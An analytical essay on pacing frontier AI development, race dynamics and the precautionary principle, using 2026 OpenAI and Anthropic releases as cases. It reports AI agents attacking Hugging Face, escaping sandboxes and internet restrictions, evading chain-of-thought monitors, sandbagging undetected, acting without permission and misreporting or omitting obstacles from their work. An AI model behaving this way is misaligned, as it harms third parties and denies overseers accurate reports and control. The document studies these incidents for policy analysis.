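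The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are clever enough to help with safety research and governance. Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause just before release rests on a similar hope. In Gan's model, the best time to start a year's pause would move to about month nine if stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned early no longer applied to later models. But starting then would leave a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for starting at once, so the timing matters much less than whether the research works.

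### What is known about safety productivity

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. The best evidence that it has become more productive is that researchers now have relevant models to study. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a slowdown made little sense then, because the models couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine" of insight, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

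The comparison is persuasive about 2023. Researchers couldn't have studied how a model breaks out of its enclosure to finish a task, as one of Anthropic's did in a simulated test, when no model could do it. But researchers may find a fault without being able to fix it, and a fix for one model may not work on the next. If half of what researchers learned were lost as capabilities rose, Gan's year-long plan would achieve its promised results only if safety research were more productive than the fitted figure. Laboratories could test this now by checking how well a safety method developed on one model works on its successors, and a government would learn more from the results than from another survey of how worried researchers are.

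Some safety gains don't require delaying new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a policy that moves computing power from customer services to safety research and leaves capability research alone. In the same scenario, if customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the period and most of the safety work comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, it falls to 14. These are good reductions for a policy that gives rivals no extra time to catch up, but they leave far more risk than a year's delay does.

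### Why a shared danger may not stop a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every competitor does not restrain them. This may be surprising, since fear of retaliation has restrained nuclear powers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers are competing for a prize worth 100 that goes entirely to whoever launches first. A launch has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each of them loses 1,000. The winner can expect 80 − 200 = −120, and the loser −200. Both would be better off if nobody launched, but a developer that expects its rival to launch gains 80 by launching first. If each stood to lose 10,000 in the catastrophe instead, the winner could expect −1,920 and the loser −2,000, so a developer would still gain 80 by launching first. The size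 of the disaster cancels out because the loser suffers it too. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers launch even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

Much depends on what each developer expects the other to do. The table shows one developer's expected result, assuming each is equally likely to win if both race.

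| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −200 |
| Race | −120 | −160 |

Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Under that condition, a developer does best to do what its rival does, so either racing or waiting can last. Tan answers that they model the choice before the race begins, whereas developers already in a race assume their rivals will keep accelerating. If so, the two sides disagree mainly about whether developers could ever believe a rival's promise to wait, and reliable inspections might make such a promise believable.

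The danger also has to be the same however many developers race. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 25 percent, joining the race would be worth −212.5, which is worse than staying out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also disagree with Tan about large dangers. In their model, two firms can race for ever if the risk of disaster is low, but a high risk rules out racing. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain in the model, which is another reason for inspections.

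Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the loser received half the prize, a developer would gain nothing by going first. Making developers liable for the damage to everyone would also remove the incentive, if the liability were large enough. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that the threat of liability would still deter reckless launches, because a developer can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. Tan doubts that smaller disasters would slow anyone down. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is a partial counterexample, since Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace, though wanting everyone to slow down doesn't mean he would slow down alone.

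### How much faster a race goes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also tries to quantify the effect of competition by imagining three companies that each choose how much computing power to spend on capability research. When they race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months. Under a common rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent instead of 75.

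Companies in the model hurry because they prefer to be paid sooner, ignore much of the danger their speed creates for others, and want to beat their rivals. At racing speed, an extra month would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.083. That is eleven times the reduction of about 0.0075 below which impatience and disregard for others would explain turning the month down, so rivalry must account for the rest. Gan didn't observe the effect of rivalry, but set its strength so that companies in the model spend half their computing power on capability research. No strength produces that result if the full-speed danger is below about 12 percent.

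If only one company adopts the cooperative pace, it achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would still leave a 54 percent chance of catastrophe if they kept racing. Each company also races harder when there are more competitors.

In the model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the cooperative pace. But real companies publish late and keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. The result is therefore more an explanation of why companies race than a policy anyone could adopt now.

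### The proposals

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want these means in place before anyone decides how much to slow development. The think tank IFP, which puts the number of signatories at over 1,300, recommends that American officials use their talks with China to draw up guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

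Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want governments to prepare, but they would avoid heavy regulation in the short term. They argue that some policies make AI safer without noticeably slowing its development. This position is attractive to anyone unsure about the danger, provided that governments can tell when to act and then act quickly.

Amodei goes further and says that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His plan has three steps:

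1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed the call, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop a model from escaping during training.

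By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed that legislation include risk assessments, audits, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

The AI Futures Project describes its options in the most detail. Gan tested versions of them under ten assumptions about how safety research works.

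| Option | Example | Effect on the chance of catastrophe in Gan's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | 21 to 68 points lower, if the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety instead |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | From 36 points lower to 12 points higher |
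| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | From 74 points lower to 24 points higher |

The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk ideal because it would let companies move quickly whenever they could show that doing so was safe. But the limit in its example is very loose. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for a year and a half, there would be about a 42 percent chance that at least one would cause an irreversible catastrophe. Outside assessors would also have to estimate that monthly risk, and nobody has shown that they can do so reliably.

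Rules about computing power are cruder but easier to check. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish whatever they did with the computing power reserved for safety. A company that used it to build better models would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors.

Its members disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now. They are confident it should start by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

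### China, cheating and stored-up computing power

The obvious objection to slowing down is that China would use the time to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that competition between the United States and China could itself become a race to the bottom on safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The AI Futures Project puts the gap at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. It also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies. Racing ahead might therefore just give China a better model to steal.

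That is a reasonable case for slowing down by months, but not for slowing down alone by many years. Gan's results also depend heavily on the length of the lead. If China needed only six months to catch up, safety research would have to be at least 72 percent as productive as the fitted figure, rather than 57 percent, for the government to keep both its promises. Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports and better defences against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures might gain time, but they also give Beijing a reason to see pacing as a way to keep China behind.

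Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

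Cheating would be easier to prevent inside one country than between two. Auditors inside American companies could check how the companies used their computing power, and whistleblowers could report violations. A company could still exploit loopholes, such as preparing training data during a pause for later use or paying an outside firm to produce it. An agreement with China would also need ways to monitor chips and to find data centres that a government had hidden. It would take longer to set up, but the AI Futures Project thinks it could gain years or even decades.

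Companies that agree to slow down together can also look like a cartel. The worry is fair, because less competition could raise prices and protect the profits of companies that already lead. Even the common rule in Gan's model maximises the companies' joint interests and leaves customers out. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single company or interest group. A speed limit set by law would avoid a private bargain, although companies would still lobby over where to set it. Governments could also abuse this power. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use vague risk assessments to punish a company they disliked, which would be harder with a fixed share of computing power that applied to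 everyone.

Another objection is that chips keep accumulating during a pause, so development could restart in a dangerous rush. The AI Futures Project calls this unused computing power "dry tinder" and has proposed that countries be able to destroy each other's if an agreement collapses. In Gan's scenario, a pause can reduce risk even if a rush follows. A year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. The effect reverses after about month 13. The result assumes that moving faster doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the rush could add more risk than the pause removed. A gradual restart would be safer than lifting every limit on the same day.

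### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some work in 2026, though for narrower reasons than those given in the 2023 letter. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to deploy. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organisations during tests, halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

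OpenAI stopped more work in September. By its account, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The company ended that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

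These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop valuable work without a law or a treaty, but weaker evidence that companies would accept the kind of delay Gan studies. At the fitted productivity, two weeks of safety research would remove only about 4 percent of later hazard with the usual share of computing power, and about 10 percent with all of it. The companies were mostly repairing their containment and testing, which can take weeks, whereas learning to build a system that wouldn't try to escape could take years. No rival had to stop at the same time. That is tolerable for two weeks, but a company that paused for a year would probably lose its lead unless its competitors had to pause too.

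## Applying the precautionary principle to the release of AI systems

Once a company has built a frontier model, someone has to decide who may use it and for what. The precautionary principle is easier to apply to this decision than to AI as a whole, because the company can test the model and can usually find something between offering it to everyone and keeping it locked away. The European Commission's guidance, together with the tests that philosophers have added to avoid paralysis, suggests a procedure:

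1. Say exactly what the company proposes to do.
2. Ask whether the evidence makes a route from that act to catastrophe plausible.
3. Work out what people could undo if it went wrong.
4. Count the dangers of waiting.
5. Choose the least restrictive measure that is enough.
6. Decide who has to show what, and to whom.
7. Set a date for looking again.

### Working through the steps

"Release" can mean several acts, and they differ most in what the company can take back.

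| Act | Who can use the model | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Chosen organisations, on the company's servers | It can quickly withdraw access from a few users it knows |
| General access | Any customer, on the company's servers | It can withdraw access, though many people may depend on the model by then |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Nothing, since copies stay in circulation |
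| Autonomous use | Anyone with access, whose agent acts without approval for each step | It can stop the agent, but not reverse what the agent has done |

Withdrawing access to a hosted AI model doesn't take back what people have already made with it. If a criminal has used the model to find a flaw in hospital software, the criminal still knows about the flaw after the provider closes the account. Releasing a model this way is therefore reversible mainly when the harms build up slowly enough for someone to notice.

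Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, doubts that the principle can guide decisions about AI. It argues that the possible harm is clearly serious enough to trigger the principle, but that experts dispute whether the evidence is strong enough. This fairly describes the argument over superintelligence. The evidence about a particular model is often much better, because a company can test whether the model finds unknown flaws in well-protected software. If it does, there is a mechanism for serious harm, whatever one thinks about an AI takeover. But that harm may fall far short of a global catastrophe, so a rule that covers only catastrophes might not apply where the Commission's broader version would.

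Claims about the dangers of waiting have to meet the same standard of evidence as claims about the dangers of release. Holding a model back can leave software flaws unrepaired, which is a plausible harm with real examples. A two-month delay could also conceivably lead to a pandemic that would otherwise have been prevented, but that possibility needs more support before it counts against a delay.

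The company releasing a model should produce the evidence about its safety, since it knows the model best and profits from the release. That profit is also a reason for someone else to judge the evidence. If a restriction has a review date, the rules should say what happens when evidence is still missing on that date. Continuing the restriction until the company produces the evidence gives it a reason to do the research, whereas letting the restriction lapse on a fixed day means the company only has to wait.

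### Gardiner's conditions

Someone using maximin would compare only the worst outcome of each option. Gardiner allows this when four conditions hold, and AI meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | Releasing one new model | Building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are very insecure | Partly met, since tests measure how often safeguards fail but not how much harm follows | Largely met, though some forecasters disagree |
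| People care little about gains above what caution guarantees | Often met for a short delay, because people keep the previous model | Strongly contested, because people alive today might gain much longer lives |
| The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes | Contested, because most known routes lead to lesser harms | Met if extinction is a real possibility |
| The outcomes are realistic | Met for serious cyberattacks, contested for global catastrophe | Contested, since Narayanan and Kapoor class the risk as speculative |

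The two columns differ most on the condition about gains. A customer who waits two months for a slightly better model loses little, whereas a dying patient might lose their life if nobody ever builds superintelligence. However, short delays can add up. If every developer waited two months six times in a row, the world would lose a year of progress, which under the middle estimate would eventually lead to about 1.6 million deaths. The condition should therefore apply to the total expected delay, not just the next two months.

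Maximin also requires a cautious option whose worst case is tolerable. A company may not have such an option if a rival is about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards. Maximin therefore fits best when the delay is short, customers have a good substitute and no rival is close behind. In other cases a company might still decide to wait, but it would have to compare the downsides of waiting with those of releasing.

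### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The procedure assumes that people will know more by the review date. Economists disagree about where that knowledge will come from, so they also disagree about whether to release AI systems early.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If the harm appears, some sectors can't switch back. A sector should switch when

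gain now > μ · λ · η · loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which any harm would appear, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss is how much worse off the sector would be if it were stuck. If adoption is fully reversible, η is zero and any immediate gain justifies switching.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that the technology is harmful. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a harmful technology would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, μ is about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent. The safest sectors therefore adopt the technology first and the most dangerous last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

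Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth raises the possible loss. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a short delay matters less. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

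The delays in the example are long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old, so the first users gain nothing. By the same formula, if the new technology were more than 25 percent better at the start, the safest sectors should adopt it immediately. Full adoption would still take more than 30 years at the lower growth rate.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the harm at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people learn only from use. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of people using the technology.

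Let b be the benefit of full use in one period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, and w the weight on the second period. If everyone uses the technology at once, they find out for certain whether it is harmful. If they can then stop, the total expected value is

b − μd + w(1 − μ)b

The last term is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves safe. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + w)b / (d + wb). (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus.) With b = 1, d = 10 and w = 0.9, the limit is about 17 percent, compared with 10 percent without learning. When μ is between these limits, people should accept an expected loss at first to find out whether the technology is safe.

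The table uses the same numbers to work out the best share of people to give access in the first period.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nobody learns anything | Use reveals the harm and people can stop | Use reveals the harm but people can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 9% | Everyone | Everyone | 57% |
| 11% | Nobody | Everyone | 44% |
| 15% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
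| 20% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

When people can't stop a release, the prospect of learning more makes an optimist more careful and can lead a mild pessimist to try a partial release. At 15 percent, the decision depends entirely on whether people can undo the release.

The two papers therefore differ mainly over whether people learn about harms as time passes or by using AI. Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's study, gives the example of job losses, which are hard to assess before firms adopt AI. Gans says laboratory tests work well for drugs and physical products, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology.

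His argument is much weaker for rare catastrophes. If 3,000 people use a model for a month without a disaster, that is good evidence that fewer than one user in a thousand would cause one in that time. But it gives almost no information about whether one in a million would. People would also learn about an unrecoverable catastrophe only by suffering it. Researchers can test for the dangerous skill in a laboratory without waiting for someone to use it.

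In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. They propose a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts this cap as new information arrives. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), proposed a similar quota that tightens or loosens as the regulator's beliefs change.

In the 2026 model, a company can't reverse its expansion, and it knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does. It also cares less than society about the harm, or gains more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule guarantees society a better result in the worst case than a cap on expansion, whatever else the company knows. Roughly, if a company this keen to expand goes slower than the cap allows, it must see some value in holding back, and society gains from its restraint. A charge on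 expansion below the cap could make the company stop even when it had no bad news. Of the rules that offer the same guarantee, the cap is also the only one that the regulator would always want to keep enforcing.

The regulator still has to decide where to set the cap. In the model, it calculates what it would do if it ran the company, which requires estimates of the harm's probability and size. The proof therefore supports the form of the rule more than any particular speed. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a slower release can also give people time to reduce the harm, which again raises Gan's question of how productive safety research is.

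### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest on the company's own scale. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests, slowed development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had only preliminary evaluations, so it was acting on a plausible danger before confirming it, as the precautionary principle recommends.

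On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model was Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also took full control of an operating system by combining several flaws. According to OpenAI, severe harm could come from criminals using the model or from the model acting without permission.

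OpenAI chose a staged release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, with paying customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, except that OpenAI set the limit itself. A few days of use by a few organisations can reveal only frequent problems.

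The evidence that the safeguards were enough is mixed. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at that rate, an attacker who tried ten different tricks would have about a 59 percent chance of at least one working, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts for abuse, so the true chance could be much lower.

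To assess the danger of the model acting on its own, OpenAI used tasks from the test during which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

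The backup, OpenAI's monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), also became weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got acts of sabotage past them. The company said its findings so far came largely from such tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol overall to break safety restrictions.

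Restricting the cyber functions targeted criminals well and left most of the model's benefits available. However, defenders had to wait for access, and OpenAI warned that its checks might also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. The restriction did less to protect against a model acting on its own. That protection depended on good alignment and on monitors that OpenAI had just found less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, but the company made the final judgement and set no public date for reconsidering general access.

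### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after that launch, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint also reports that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

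A milder measure might have been to release the model but require a person to approve each important step. However, that person would rely partly on the model's account of what it had done and planned to do. If that account is unreliable, approval gives little protection, so withholding the model was reasonable even under a rule that prefers the least restrictive measure. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra, so they lost little by waiting.

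Jain said that OpenAI also wants its models to be safe inside the company, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Yet in its analysis of Astra, OpenAI says that unauthorised actions are a danger during development as well as after release. A company that withholds a model from the public but keeps using it internally still needs to make a separate decision about internal use.

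OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but its reports on its own work were more likely to leave out obstacles it had met, a fault similar to one of those that had held back GPT-6.1. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that even similar scores are a bad sign, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

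GPT-6.2 may have been more honest than GPT-6.1 but less honest than GPT-6. Without a published standard for accurate reporting, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough or the company accepted more risk. Writing the standard down before the tests would make it harder for the company to weaken it as a release date approaches.

The November release also made the drawbacks of precaution clearer. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with tighter default restrictions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), the company admits that the restrictions limit some legitimate research and that its new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

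### If the weights were open

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model for the second time that summer, PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports. Altman explained that once the weights are out "they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model in August.

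If a company published the weights of a model with Astra's cyber skills, it could no longer reserve some functions for trusted testers, monitor accounts or stop an agent that misbehaved. People could also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Without the measures that made Astra's hosted release defensible, the company's main options would be to publish the model, wait, or publish a weaker one.

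Unlike hosted access, open weights let researchers examine the model directly and let companies rely on it without fear of losing access. These benefits might justify publishing the weights later, after defenders have used a hosted version to repair the flaws it can find. New flaws would keep appearing, so the developer would need evidence that defenders could keep up.

The official versions of the principle often give different answers:

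| Decision | Weak (Rio) | Proportionate (European Commission) | Strong (Wingspread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hosted | Release it with any safeguards worth their cost | Stage the release, restrict the cyber functions and set a review date | Wait until OpenAI shows that its safeguards work even if the model tries to evade them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, hosted | Either choice is allowed | Wait until the model reports its work accurately | Wait |
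| A model with Astra's skills, open weights | Uncertainty is no excuse for skipping affordable safeguards, but publication may be allowed | Offer hosted access first and publish only if defenders can keep up | Do not publish until the company shows it is safe enough |

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra was closest to the proportionate version of the precautionary principle, except that the company set no review date and judged its own evidence. The strong version would probably have delayed the launch. It is hard to say for how long, because nobody has shown how to reliably monitor a model that tries to evade monitoring.

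### How precautionary the existing rules are

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers don't have to prove that harm is impossible or get approval before release, although the European Commission can restrict or recall a model afterwards. The Act is therefore more precautionary about gathering evidence than about release. A recall would work for a hosted model, but it would come too late for a model whose weights had already been published.

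Developers' own thresholds can be stricter about timing. OpenAI's framework required it to slow down because a dangerous capability was possible, before anyone had confirmed it. The framework also applies during development, which rules about release would miss. But OpenAI writes the thresholds and decides when a model has reached them. To release Astra, it required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without defining this numerically.

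In September 2026, OpenAI also proposed safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because the developer has to make the argument, it comes close to Wingspread's burden of proof without demanding complete safety. How well it protects people depends on who assesses the argument and whether they can reject it. An audit law such as the one in Illinois adds an outside check on a company's claims. Auditors can find out whether a company followed its own procedures, but those procedures may be weak, so an audit cannot replace a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

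*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that precautionary rules made for earlier "big data" software fit generative models badly, and recommends rules for particular applications instead of general ones. This is a strong objection to rules that sort systems by intended use. Officials can test how well a hiring program ranks job applicants, but a general model might write a poem for one customer and search for software flaws for another.

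That is also a reason to regulate the model as well as its applications. A rule for hospitals would not have covered Astra's ability to break into a browser. The AI Act already has separate duties for general-purpose models, and developers base their thresholds on what a model can do, whatever its intended use. Rules for particular applications are still better where the harm depends on the setting, as with a wrong diagnosis or an unfair hiring decision. People can usually correct such mistakes and learn from them.
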